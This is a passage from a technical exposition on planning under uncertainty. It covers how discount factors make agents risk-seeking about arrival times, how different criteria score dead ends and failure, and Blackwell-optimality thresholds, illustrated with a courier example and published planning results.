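Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, give an example in which the best action depends on the cost incurred in reaching the current state. A risk-seeking agent, whose utility is minus the square root of its total cost, must choose between a certain cost of 0.48 and an even chance of 0.10 or 1.00. It should gamble if it has already incurred a cost of 0.10, but take the certain cost if it has already incurred 1.00, because the square-root curve straightens as the total grows, making the agent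 less risk-seeking. The state alone therefore doesn't contain enough information for planning. A planner could add the accumulated cost to the state, but this can make the problem much larger.

Replacing each step's cost with its utility and leaving the planning algorithm unchanged does not solve this problem, because the utility of a sum generally differs from the sum of the utilities. An exponential utility turns the sum into a product, so the value of s steps followed by t more is γ^s × γ^t. Planning one step at a time works because each step contributes its own factor.

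Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, show how to convert the equations for exponential utility into those for discounted reward by treating each action's factor as its own discount factor. A planner that discounts a fixed reward for reaching the goal is therefore risk-seeking about time, even if its designer chose discounting only for convenience.

### Turning a taste for risk into a chance of success

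Howard and Matheson's analysis of processes of infinite duration assumed that there was no goal and that every stationary policy kept the process moving among all the states. Koenig and Simmons adapted the method to problems that end when the process reaches a goal, and found that a planner that does not model risk, or even cost, can solve them.

Their construction changes the transition probabilities. Suppose an action costs k steps and leads to some next state with probability p. Replace p with pγ^k, and set the cost to zero. The new probabilities for an action no longer add up to one, so send the agent with the missing probability to an extra state, a sink from which it can never reach the goal. In this new problem, find the plan with the highest probability of reaching the goal. (Koenig and Simmons write the risk parameter as a number greater than one, which is 1/γ in the notation used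 here.)

This is the random deadline again, except that the chance of stopping now depends on the action's cost. The factors along a journey multiply to γ raised to its total cost, so each plan's probability of success in the new problem equals its score in the old one. The two problems therefore rank all plans identically.

Slower actions are more likely to end in the sink. In one of Koenig and Simmons's examples, a robot arm rearranges and paints blocks. Moving a block takes a minute and succeeds 10% of the time; otherwise the block falls on the table. With γ = 0.5 per minute, the move succeeds with probability 0.05, drops the block on the table with probability 0.45, and ends in the sink with probability 0.5. Painting takes three minutes and always works without discounting, but with discounting it succeeds with probability 0.125 and otherwise ends in the sink.

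The arm can reach a goal arrangement in six minutes for certain. One of the riskier plans averages 19.3 minutes and another 21, but either can finish in three if the moves go well. With γ applied per minute, the certain plan is best when γ is above about 0.39, the 19.3-minute plan is best from there down to about 0.01, and the 21-minute plan is best below that. So the arm should gamble only if discounting removes more than about three-fifths of the value every minute. The courier switched at a discount of 2% per step because her gamble was only one step slower on average, whereas the arm's gambles are at least 13 minutes slower.

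Their other example is closer to ordinary route-finding. An agent in a grid can take a 13-minute or a 15-minute path, and its moves sometimes slip sideways. On the 13-minute path, a slip can carry it down a slope that it cannot climb again, forcing it to retrace part of its route. A risk-neutral agent takes this path only if its moves are reliable enough. The more risk-seeking the agent, the less reliability it requires. In the limit, it takes the 13-minute path however unreliable its moves are, because that path is still shorter in the best case.

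A designer sometimes wants a risk-seeking agent. Koenig and Simmons imagine a robot in a race to find a coffee pot, built by a team that wants to win and doesn't care whether it otherwise comes second or last. If the robot is probably a little slower than its rivals, a plan with a variable finishing time gives it a better chance of first place. A delivery firm that pays its staff by the hour doesn't have this reason to prefer variable finishing times.

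### Risk-seeking about time, neutral about reward

In reinforcement learning, people usually call an agent that maximises average discounted reward risk-neutral. This label describes the agent's attitude to discounted reward, so it is consistent with the agent being risk-seeking about arrival times.

The courier's discounted reward is γ^T, and her score is its average. At γ = 0.9, the gamble gives her a discounted reward of either 0.900 or 0.109, and she is indifferent between the gamble and a certain discounted reward of 0.505. She is therefore risk-neutral in discounted reward, and her preference for risky arrival times comes entirely from the curve that converts arrival time into discounted reward.

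Since ln(γ^T) = −λT, an agent that minimises expected time also maximises the expected logarithm of its discounted reward. The logarithm is concave, so this agent is risk-averse about discounted reward and risk-neutral about time. Whether this agent or one that maximises expected discounted reward should be called "risk-neutral" depends on whether the person they work for cares about steps or discounted reward.

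*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) treats discounting and risk as separate settings. In its example, an agent on a grid commits to one of several targets. One is near but has an all-or-nothing reward, another is at a middling distance and has no risk, and a third is far away and nearly riskless. The best plan is different for each of the six combinations of two discount curves (exponential with γ = 0.8, and hyperbolic) and three attitudes to risk in the total discounted reward. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting moves the risk-neutral agent to an earlier target and both risk-averse agents to later ones, because the hyperbolic curve discounts more steeply at first and less steeply later.

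This separation solves only part of the courier's problem. If the risk setting is plain averaging, her attitude to timing still comes from the discount curve. With an exponential curve, a single number determines both how much value a certain delay removes and how much value variability in the delay adds back. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) state in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* that anyone who follows the standard economic model, expected discounted utility, must be risk-seeking over the date of a fixed prize. Almost all the people in their experiment violated this.

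An impatient employer who doesn't want to favour uncertain arrival times can use other rules. Mu and colleagues prove that many of these rules agree with exponential discounting when dates are certain and still leave choices unchanged when the same independent delay is added to both options. One such rule scores each plan by γ^(E[T]). When γ = 0.9, each step of certain delay lowers the score by 10%, as in exponential discounting, but plans with random arrival times are ranked by their expected time.

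The preference for variable timing also extends to benefits that last. *Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems* (2024) proves that an exponential discounter prefers variable arrival times for information, and notes that this is separate from the result about prizes because information stays useful after it arrives. Suppose an agent receives a steady benefit from step T onwards, and a benefit at step t has weight w(t). Arriving at T instead of T + 1 gains w(T). If the weights decline over time, each further step of delay loses less value than the one before, so the total value is convex in T. The weights need only decline, not be convex. An agent that stays at its goal under discounted visitation is an example, with weights γ^t and a total of γ^T/(1 − γ).

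### Events worth postponing

So far the agent has wanted T to be small. Suppose instead that the event is a bill, a breakdown or a crash, and that it costs the agent 1 when it happens. The agent now maximises −E[γ^T], and Jensen's inequality gives

−E[γ^T] ≤ −γ^(E[T]).

When a loss has a fixed expected date, variation in its timing makes the agent worse off. Discounting gives a later loss less weight, but each further delay reduces that weight by a smaller amount, so the chance of a much later loss does not make up for the chance of a much earlier one.

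Suppose a bill falls due at step 1 or step 21 with equal probability. At γ = 0.9 its discounted cost is 0.505, while a bill due at step 11 for certain costs 0.314. The equivalent certain time is 6.5 steps, as it was for the courier's gamble, but here an earlier date is worse. The agent would therefore prefer a bill due at step 7 for certain, even though that is four steps earlier than the random bill's average due date.

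The same thing happens if the agent earns a reward for every step before the event. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down at step T. Its average discounted total is that of the charge per step with the sign reversed,

(1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ),

which falls as E[γ^T] rises. At γ = 0.9, a machine that breaks down at step 1 or 21 earns 4.95 on this measure, and one that always lasts 7 steps earns 5.22. Without the discount, the first machine earns 11 on average and the second 7. An owner who wants the longest average running time would buy the wrong machine by using the discount.

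This is the case where the bracket in the formula for combined rewards is negative. When the bracket is positive, the agent prefers the event to happen sooner and prefers its timing to be variable. Both preferences reverse when the bracket is negative, because they come from the same curve.

Finance has examples of both cases. Liang and colleagues' investor is trying to hasten a purchase, and they cite a related model by Yang and Huang in which the investor minimises a discounted penalty for bankruptcy. Some problems combine the two. For example, the aircraft that must reach its destination without a collision might earn 1 on arrival and lose 1 in a collision, with both amounts discounted. For given probabilities of arrival and collision, the planner will then accept a later average arrival if the arrival time is sufficiently more variable, and an earlier average collision if the collision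 time is sufficiently more predictable.

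## How very late arrival and no arrival are scored

At γ = 0.9 the courier's gamble scores 0.505. The gate is open half the time, letting her arrive in one step, and this contributes 0.450. The way round contributes the other 0.055, so the gamble can't score less than 0.450 however long the way round becomes. In the table, the way round grows from 21 steps to 100, then to a million, and is finally replaced by a dead end, a state from which she can never reach the house.

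| Arrival time if the gate is shut | Expected time | Discounted score (γ = 0.9) | Equivalent certain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 steps | 11 | 0.505 | 6.5 |
| 100 steps | 50.5 | 0.450 | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 steps | about 500,000 | 0.450 | 7.6 |
| Never | infinite | 0.450 | 7.6 |

The safe route scores 0.349, so a courier who maximises the discounted score tries the lane in all four cases. In the last case she would prefer the lane even to a road that always takes 8 steps, which scores 0.430, although by taking the lane she would fail to deliver half of her parcels.

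### How far ahead a discount reaches

An arrival after step t is worth less than γ^t, so changing what happens after step t can affect the score by at most γ^t times the probability of not having arrived by then.

This limit shrinks on a scale of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. An arrival after k periods of that length is worth at most e^(−k), because −ln γ is at least 1 − γ. That bound is 37% after one period, 5% after three and 0.7% after five. At γ = 0.9, an arrival after 100 steps, or ten periods, is worth about 0.00003.

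Ignoring the difference between such long delays is right if γ describes a real hazard, because parcels due at step 100 and at step 1,000,000 will both almost certainly never arrive. If γ is used only for computational convenience, the employer is still waiting at step 100 and has good reason to care how much longer the parcel will take. A hyperbolic discount function preserves more of the difference between long delays.

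The discount also puts a price on failure. A plan that arrives at step d with probability p, and otherwise never, scores pγ^d. With λ = −ln γ, its equivalent certain time is

d + ln(1/p)/λ.

A given chance of failure thus adds the same number of steps whether the journey is short or long. At γ = 0.9, a 50% chance of never arriving counts as 6.6 extra steps, and a 1% chance as a tenth of a step. At γ = 0.99, the figures are 69 steps and 1 step. A designer who picks γ to express impatience also sets this penalty, perhaps without noticing. The γ needed to keep an agent off risky shortcuts varies from problem to problem.

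### Any chance of failure makes expected time infinite

Expected time has the opposite defect, because E[T] is infinite if the agent has even a tiny chance of never arriving, no matter how fast it is when it does arrive.

Suppose one policy arrives in 5 steps with probability 0.99 and otherwise never arrives, while another arrives in 500 steps with probability 0.01 and otherwise never arrives. Both have an infinite expected time, so the expected-time objective ranks them equal. It also ranks a policy that always arrives in a million steps above one that arrives in a single step but has a one-in-a-billion chance of never arriving.

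The standard theory of stochastic shortest path problems, in which the agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost, avoids this difficulty by assuming that a proper policy exists. A proper policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld point out in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* that this assumption rules out many practical problems, such as sending a rover to Mars or steering a robot through a building with staircases. It can also be hard to check whether a given problem has dead ends.

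If the agent can be sure of avoiding dead ends from its known starting state, minimizing expected time still gives the best policy from there. But value iteration, the usual planning algorithm, may never finish, because its estimate of the time to the goal from a dead end grows forever. Kolobov and colleagues show that a search from the starting state can still work. As the estimates for dead ends grow, actions that risk leading to them look worse, until the search drops those actions from its plan.

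If every policy has some chance of reaching a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected time to the goal. Better computation doesn't help, so the agent needs a different objective.

### Certain arrival with an infinite average

An agent's expected time to the goal can be infinite even when it is certain to arrive. Suppose it starts one place from the goal on a street that goes on forever in the other direction. It follows a symmetric random walk, moving one place towards the goal or one place away at each step with equal probability.

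Let m be the average time to the goal from one place away. An agent two places away needs m steps on average to get back to one place away, and m more to reach the goal. So

m = 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 2m = 1 + m,

which no finite m satisfies. The agent has an 8% chance of needing more than 100 steps and a 0.8% chance of needing more than 10,000. The chance of needing more than t steps does shrink to zero, which is why arrival is certain. But it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, and the sum of these chances over all t, which is the expected time, is infinite.

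The discounted score x is finite and easy to find. From two places away the agent has to complete two such journeys in succession, which is worth x², so

x = γ(½ + ½x²), and x = (1 − √(1 − γ²))/γ.

At γ = 0.9 the score is 0.627, the same as for arriving with certainty after 4.4 steps. The equivalent time is 14.1 steps at γ = 0.99 and 44.7 at γ = 0.999, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

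At γ = 0.9, the discounting agent prefers this walk to a road that always takes 5 steps, while an agent that minimises expected time would choose even a road of a million steps over it. The expected-time agent gives up a 50% chance of arriving on the first step to avoid outcomes that are individually very unlikely.

The walk needs infinitely many states, because in a finite MDP an agent with a stationary policy has an infinite expected time only if it may never arrive. To see why, suppose that arrival is certain and that the MDP has n states. Every state the agent can get into then has a path to the goal of fewer than n steps. Since there are finitely many states, the chance of arriving within the next n steps is at least some positive number p, wherever the agent is. The chance that the agent has still not arrived after kn steps is then at most (1 − p)^k. This falls geometrically as k grows,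 so the expected time is at most n/p, which may be very large but is finite.

*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) proves more generally that, under any stationary policy in a finite MDP, the runs that reach the goal have a finite average cost, even if other runs never reach it.

The policy has to be stationary for the argument to work. Suppose an agent one step from the goal can either go or wait, and on its kth opportunity it goes with probability 1/(k + 1). It is still waiting after k opportunities with probability

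½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1).

The probability that the agent has not arrived after k steps is 1/(k + 1), which tends to zero, so the agent arrives with probability 1. But the expected time is the sum of these probabilities over all k, which is infinite even though there are only two states. The probability of going to the goal falls toward zero with each step, so no positive p is a lower bound for every step.

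### Averaging over successful runs

Averaging the arrival time over only the runs that reach the goal gives a finite value, but it rewards the wrong behaviour.

If the shut gate is a dead end, the courier takes 1 step on average over the runs in which she delivers the parcel. The safe route takes 10 steps, so the gamble looks ten times as fast, and it would even if the gate were open only once in a thousand attempts.

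The courier could even improve her average by failing on purpose. With the original way round, the gamble always succeeds and takes 11 steps on average. If she instead abandons the parcel whenever she finds the gate shut, only the one-step deliveries count and her average falls to 1. A learning system that measures distances only from its successful runs can make the same mistake.

In *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca*, a dissertation on planning with dead ends, Crispino (2023) notes that averages of this kind make sense only for comparing policies with the same probability of success. Neither of two such policies can gain by turning slow successes into failures.

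### A finite price for failure

Kolobov and colleagues' first remedy is to charge the agent a finite penalty D for failing. They give the example of a music fan who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get her there on time but costs a great deal. An ordinary flight is much cheaper, but she may miss her connection. If she misses the concert, she loses only the price of the concert ticket, so she should take the ordinary flight.

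Charging D only at dead ends has an odd consequence, which Kolobov and colleagues show with a small example. In some state, the only available action costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε,

so the state counts as worse than a dead end, even though the agent might still succeed from it. Raising D doesn't help, because the total always exceeds D by ε. Their solution is to let the agent give up anywhere by paying D. No state then costs more than D, and the agent gives up when it expects going on to cost more than that.

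With D = 100, if the shut gate is a dead end, the courier's gamble has an expected cost of 1 + ½ × 100 = 51, so she takes the safe route, which has a cost of 10. If the way round brings her to the door at step 100, the gamble's expected cost is 50.5. If it brings her there only at step 1,000,000, she gives up at the gate and the expected cost is again 51. Like discounting, the penalty stops distinguishing between very long delays, but it does so at a sharp cutoff. Each expected step counts in full until giving up has a lower expected cost, and any further delay adds nothing.

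The courier's choice depends heavily on D. With D = 15, she tries the lane even when the way round takes only 20 more steps, because she plans to give up if the gate is shut. That plan scores 8.5 on average, against 10 for the safe route. With D = 1, she doesn't set out, because even trying the lane scores 1.5 on average.

A penalty can also make an agent abandon a goal that it was certain to reach. Suppose the agent on the random walk may give up at a cost of 100. If it gives up whenever it gets N places from the goal, it takes N − 1 steps on average and gives up with probability 1/N, for an expected cost of

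N − 1 + 100/N.

The best choice is N = 10, with an expected cost of 19. This is modest compared with the earlier infinite expected time, but the chance of success has fallen from 100% to 90%.

### Success first, then cost

Kolobov and colleagues consider climbers planning an ascent of Mount Everest, where a dead end means a fatal accident. They treat the cost of death as infinite, which makes the expected cost of every plan infinite. They therefore first find the plans with the highest probability of reaching the summit, then choose from these the one with the lowest average cost over successful runs.

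Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed the same order of priorities in the same year and worked out how to compute the average. Let P(s) be the probability of reaching the goal from state s, and C(s) the average cost of the runs from s that do reach it. For a fixed policy whose steps each cost one unit,

C(s) = Σ p(s, s′) × P(s′)/P(s) × [1 + C(s′)],

where p(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. The factor P(s′)/P(s) adjusts the probabilities because we are looking only at runs that succeed. If the agent is twice as likely to succeed from s′ as from s, moves to s′ are twice as common among the successful runs as among all runs.

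Choosing each action only to maximise the success probability can produce an agent that never reaches the goal. In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, the best available chance of success is 95%, and the agent can also stand still. Standing still for one step preserves that chance, so it has the same value as acting now in the equation for the best success probability, and the agent may keep choosing it forever. Minimising cost in the second stage prevents this as long as every step has a positive cost.

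Teichteil-Königsbuch compared this method with planners that minimise discounted cost. In two benchmark domains where no policy was sure to succeed, the discounting planners found the same policies as this method when γ was above 0.95 in one domain and above 0.3 in the other. All failures in these domains had the same discounted cost, so the planners could not lower their cost by choosing one kind of failure over another. The discounting planners did worse on a grid with two routes, where doors could shut permanently with probability 0.25. Once a door had shut, each further move cost 1 extra on one route and 3 extra on the other. The second route was more direct and less risky, but being trapped there cost more, and the discounting planners had a lower probability of success even with γ above 0.99. In the courier's problem, by contrast, every run that never arrives has the same discounted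 cost, 1/(1 − γ), because each step costs one unit.

*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) also puts the success probability first, but then minimises a cost that includes failed runs. As Crispino explains, this criterion counts the cost of a failed run until the agent enters a dead end.

The two criteria can rank plans differently. Suppose two plans each succeed 90% of the time. Plan A takes 10 steps when it succeeds and 1,000 steps to reach a dead end when it fails. Plan B takes 11 steps when it succeeds and 1 step to reach a dead end when it fails. Under Teichteil-Königsbuch's criterion, A is better, because 10 is less than 11. Under the criterion of Trevizan and colleagues, B is better, because A has a cost of 109 and B has a cost of 10. If the steps on a failed run use fuel or someone's working day,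 B is clearly better.

### A bonus for arriving

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, propose a criterion that allows a small loss in the chance of success in return for a large saving in cost. GUBS stands for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantics". It gives each run the utility

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it doesn't,

where C is the total cost of the run, u is a function that decreases as the cost rises, and K is a fixed bonus for success. The agent maximises the average of U.

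The function u has to be bounded, and r is the difference between its upper and lower bounds. If K is greater than r, the agent prefers any run that reaches the goal to any run that doesn't, whatever their costs, because a lower cost can raise u by at most r. This holds for individual runs, but when choosing between policies, which are gambles over runs, the agent may still accept a slightly lower chance of success.

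Freire and Delgado calculate how much lower it can be. Suppose a safer policy succeeds with probability P and a riskier one with a smaller probability P′. Let b be the lower bound of u. At worst, the safer policy always has the highest possible cost, and its average utility is b + KP. At best, the riskier policy costs nothing when it succeeds, and its average utility is b + (r + K)P′. The agent can therefore prefer the riskier policy only if

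P′/P > K/(r + K).

With r = 1 and K = 89, for example, a policy that succeeds 89% of the time can never score higher than one that succeeds 90% of the time, even if the first costs 1 and the second costs 1,000. With K = r, only a policy that succeeds more than half the time can score higher than one that is certain to succeed.

Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, study the case in which u is exponential. If each step costs one unit, their utility is u(C) = γ^C, a run that never arrives has u = 0, and the value of a policy at the start is

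E[γ^T] + K × P(T < ∞).

One possible score is the discounted-arrival score plus K times the probability of ever arriving. At γ = 0.9 with K = 1, the safe route scores 1.349. If the shut gate is a dead end, the gamble scores 0.450 + 0.5 = 0.950, so the courier takes the safe route, as she does for any K above about 0.2.

If the way round takes a million steps, the gamble is worth 1.450 and she tries the lane. No value of K changes this, because she is certain to arrive by either route and collect the whole bonus. The bonus separates arriving late from never arriving, but under the exponential a delay of a million steps still scores almost the same as a delay of a hundred. A designer who cares about that difference needs another function u. Since u must be bounded, it eventually has to flatten out, so changing it only moves the problem to longer delays.

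The bonus also makes the best action depend on how much time has already passed. After C steps, the first term is multiplied by γ^C, while the second does not change. Suppose K = 2, and the gate is open 95% of the time and leads to a dead end otherwise. At the start, the lane is worth 0.855 + 1.9 = 2.755 and the main road 0.349 + 2 = 2.349, so the courier tries the lane. If she had already travelled 16 steps when she reached the same junction, she would take the main road, because the lane's advantage in the first term would be less than 0.1, while its 5% risk of failure would still reduce the second term by 0.1.

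As with Koenig and Simmons's square-root utility, a planner therefore has to include the accumulated cost in the state. In Freire and Delgado's larger MDP, an action that raises the total cost from C to C + c earns a reward of u(C + c) − u(C), and these rewards add up to u of the final total minus a constant. The larger MDP could have infinitely many states, but Freire and colleagues prove that, for exponential utility, the best policy stops changing once the accumulated cost passes some finite value. Beyond that value, the agent maximizes the probability of reaching the goal and uses the exponential utility only to break ties.

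A version of Q-learning can also use GUBS. It keeps an estimate for each combination of state, accumulated cost and action, up to some maximum cost, and needs no discount. On small river-crossing grids, its success probabilities and costs were close to those of a planner with full knowledge of the environment. In another grid task with a large K, it found slower policies than the planner. The bonus left only tiny differences between the values of good and bad actions, and the learner sometimes moved in loops.

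### How much success a criterion may give up

Crispino uses a number α between 0 and 1 to measure how strongly a criterion prioritizes the probability of success. A criterion has α-strong probability-to-goal priority if, in every MDP, any policy it ranks at least as high as another has at least α times the other's probability of success. With α = 1 this is strict priority, under which no saving in cost makes up for a lower probability of success. With α = 0 every criterion meets the condition.

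A criterion that puts success first satisfies the condition for every α up to 1. GUBS satisfies it for any α below 1 if K is at least rα/(1 − α). With r = 1 and α = 0.95, K must be at least 19. This minimum depends only on u and α, so the designer can set K without knowing the environment.

Discounting has no such guarantee. At γ = 0.9, a 1 in 30,000 chance of arriving on the first step, with no chance afterwards, scores higher than a certain arrival after 100 steps. The longer the certain route, the smaller the chance that can outscore it. Similarly, an agent that can give up for a penalty D of 100 would rather do so at once than take a route of 101 steps that is certain to succeed. Freire and Delgado show that for any two policies with different success probabilities, a large enough penalty makes the more successful one score higher, as does a γ close enough to one if the agent also receives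 a reward at the goal. But no single value of D or γ works for every MDP, and Crispino proves that none guarantees α-strong priority for any α above zero.

The table applies each criterion to the courier's choice between the safe route and the gamble.

| Criterion | Shut gate means arrival at step 1,000,000 | Shut gate is a dead end | α-strong priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time | Safe route | Safe route | Only α = 0 |
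| Discounted arrival, γ = 0.9 | Gamble | Gamble | Only α = 0 |
| Average over successful runs | Safe route | Gamble | Only α = 0 |
| Penalty, D = 100 | Safe route | Safe route | Only α = 0 |
| Success first, then cost | Safe route | Safe route | Every α up to 1 |
| GUBS, u = 0.9^C, K = 1 | Gamble | Safe route | α up to ½ |

Expected time fails the test because it ranks all policies that may fail as equal, including those with very different chances of success.

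### The cost of strict priority

Strict priority has no parameters to set, and an agent that follows it never accepts a lower probability of success to reduce expected cost. But Freire and Delgado prove that such an agent can accept an arbitrarily large increase in expected cost for an arbitrarily small increase in its probability of success.

They illustrate this with a swimmer who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. Each stroke takes her one place forward with probability 0.8, and otherwise the current carries her one place towards the waterfall. She can walk upstream before swimming, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. If the crossing takes five successful strokes and she enters the water 20 places from the waterfall, her chance of going over it is about 1 in 20 billion, but under strict priority she still has to walk to the bridge.

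In Crispino's everyday examples, a traveller who maximises the chance of catching a flight might leave for the airport days early. A student who believes that every extra hour of study improves the chance of passing an exam would spend all available time studying, and an engineer might likewise spend every available hour on preventive maintenance of an aircraft. Hardly anyone behaves like this, even when the goal matters a great deal to them.

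The Everest example is the best case for strict priority, but it assumes the climbers will go. People who gave death an infinite penalty would stay at home. Those who climb have accepted some risk of death to reach the summit, so they might also accept a very small extra risk to avoid, say, another month on the mountain.

Another way to limit the trade is to set a minimum probability of success, such as 95% of the highest achievable, and minimise cost subject to that. This can also go wrong when giving up is free and the only route always succeeds. The lowest-cost way to meet the requirement is then to take the route 95% of the time and abandon the task at random the other 5%. A policy that is optimal under GUBS with a positive K never does this, because a failed run loses the bonus and gets the lowest possible utility however little it cost.

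## Discount factors near one, and planning without a discount

When γ is close enough to 1, plain discounting also gives strict priority to reaching the goal, so the agent maximises its probability of arriving and uses the arrival time only to break ties. How close γ has to be to 1 depends on the problem, and the bounds that cover every problem are too weak to help in practice. If the agent can be certain of arriving, it is often simpler to drop the discount and minimise expected time directly.

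### What a small discount puts first

Write γ = 1 − ε, p for the probability of arriving, and L for the average arrival time over the runs that arrive. An arrival at step t is worth (1 − ε)^t, which is 1 − εt plus a correction of at most ε²t(t − 1)/2. Averaging over the successful runs and multiplying by p gives

E[γ^T] = p − εpL + R,

where the remainder R lies between 0 and ½ε²p times the average of T(T − 1) over the successful runs.

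When ε is small enough, the policy with the larger p scores higher. If two policies have the same p, the one with the smaller L scores higher. If they also have the same L, the ranking depends on R, which is larger for the policy with the more variable arrival time, in line with the variance formula.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible probability of success and, among the policies with that probability, the smallest L. They apply this to language models that write out their reasoning before answering, where each token (a word or piece of a word) is a step and the goal is a correct answer.

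The theorem assumes that every run ends within a fixed number of steps H, which bounds the remainder by ε²H(H − 1)/2 for every policy. Ayoub and colleagues discount by γ^(T−1), so their bound is slightly smaller. The expansion also works without a time limit if the MDP is finite and the policy stationary, because the successful runs then have a finite average length. It fails for the random walk on the endless street, where the average length is infinite. The walk's score falls short of 1 by about √(2ε), which for small ε is far more than any fixed multiple of ε.

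To guarantee that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists, Ayoub and colleagues also assume that the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. Suppose an agent passes two junctions that look identical to it, so it has to take the shortcut with the same probability q at both. The journey takes 10 steps with no shortcut and 9 with one, but taking both leads to a dead end. The score is

(1 − q)²γ^10 + 2q(1 − q)γ^9,

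which is highest at q = ε/(1 + ε). At γ = 0.99 the agent should take each shortcut about 1% of the time. The best q shrinks as γ rises but never reaches 0, so each γ has its own best policy and none is Blackwell optimal. If the agent can't randomise, it has only two policies, and never taking the shortcut is best at every γ. Ayoub and colleagues train models that randomise, but they apply the existence result to versions that always pick the most probable token, and there are finitely many of those.

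### Time spent on failed runs

Discounted arrival does not depend on how long a failed run lasts. The two plans from the comparison of success-first criteria each succeed 90% of the time. Plan A takes 10 steps when it succeeds and 1,000 when it fails, while plan B takes 11 steps when it succeeds and 1 when it fails. At γ = 0.999, plan A scores 0.891 and plan B scores 0.890. If the agent instead earns an undiscounted 1 for success and loses 0.001 for each step until the run ends, plan A scores 0.791 and plan B scores 0.890.

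Ayoub and colleagues say that a small negative reward per step is equivalent to discounting in their setting. That needs a qualification. With a charge of c per step and an average length F for the failed runs, the undiscounted total is

p − c[pL + (1 − p)F].

A small enough per-step penalty also ranks policies first by their probability of success, but it breaks ties by the average length of all runs, including failures. The exact equivalence between a discounted penalty and a discounted reward depends on the agent incurring the penalty forever if it never reaches the goal. A language model stops incurring it after giving a wrong answer, so the equivalence does not hold. Since a long wrong answer uses as much computation as a long right one, the penalty reflects the computation used more closely than the discounted reward does.

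### When γ is close enough to one

Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy. The score of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the scores of two policies are equal either at every γ or at only finitely many values. Because there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, their ranking by score stops changing once γ is close enough to 1.

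*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. For the courier, it is about 0.9801.

A planner is guaranteed to return a Blackwell-optimal policy only if every policy that is optimal at its γ is Blackwell optimal, not just one of them. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, an action is optimal at every γ from ½ upwards, but another action ties with it at γ = ¾. A planner run at ¾ could return the second action, which is not Blackwell optimal, so the Blackwell discount factor is ¾ rather than ½. They note that earlier work, including that of Dewanto and Gallagher, often overlooked this distinction.

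A policy can also stop being optimal and then become optimal again as γ rises. Suppose one route reaches the goal at step 1 with probability 2/7 and at step 3 otherwise, while another reaches it at step 2 with probability 13/14 and otherwise never does. The first route is better when γ is below 0.5 or above 0.8, and the second is better in between. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, with suitable rewards, two policies can alternate as the better one any number of times and at any chosen values of γ. So a designer who gets the same policy at a few values of γ can't conclude that those values are high enough.

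Even in simple problems the threshold can be very close to 1. Suppose one route always takes 101 steps, while another takes 1 step but has a 1% chance of never arriving. The certain route scores higher only if

γ^101 > 0.99γ, or γ > 0.99^(1/100),

which is about 0.9999. At γ = 0.999 the certain route scores 0.904 and the risky one 0.989.

More generally, if the certain route takes d extra steps to avoid a probability q of failure, γ must exceed (1 − q)^(1/d). For small q, this means 1 − γ must be less than about q/d.

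| Extra steps | Chance of failure avoided | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.9895 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.999999 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.99999999 |

In the last row, a Blackwell-optimal agent walks 10,000 extra steps to avoid one failure in 10,000 attempts. A designer may well not want that, for the same reasons that count against strict priority, and would then have no reason to set γ so high.

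Dewanto and Gallagher estimated the threshold at about 0.83 in a small grid-navigation problem. In three families of environments, they found that the threshold changed with the number of states and with a constant in the reward, so a discount factor that works in one environment may fail in a larger version of it.

### Bounds that cover every problem

A planner who knew an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor could set γ above it and use any standard discounted method. Grand-Clément and Petrik give the first such bound that makes no assumption about how the states are connected. It applies when all transition probabilities and rewards are fractions with a common denominator m. If there are S states and the numerators of the rewards are at most r in size, the threshold is below 1 − η, where

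η = 1/(2N^(N/2+2)(C + 1)^N), N = 2S − 1, C = 2S·r·m^(2S)·4^S.

In the proof, the values of γ at which two policies tie are roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients. This polynomial also has a root at γ = 1, and results from number theory limit how close two different roots can be.

The courier's problem has S = 31, m = 2 and r = 2, so η is about 10^(−2463). The true gap between her threshold and 1 is about 0.02.

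Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, improved the bound, and Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improved it again. The latest version uses the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ. With n states, whole-number rewards of size at most W and transition probabilities with common denominator M, a discounted planner is certain to find a Blackwell-optimal policy if

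ρ < 1/(4W·M^(n−1)·B),

where B is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounding down. For the courier, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10^(−19). This is an enormous improvement, but ordinary double-precision arithmetic still rounds the resulting γ to 1.

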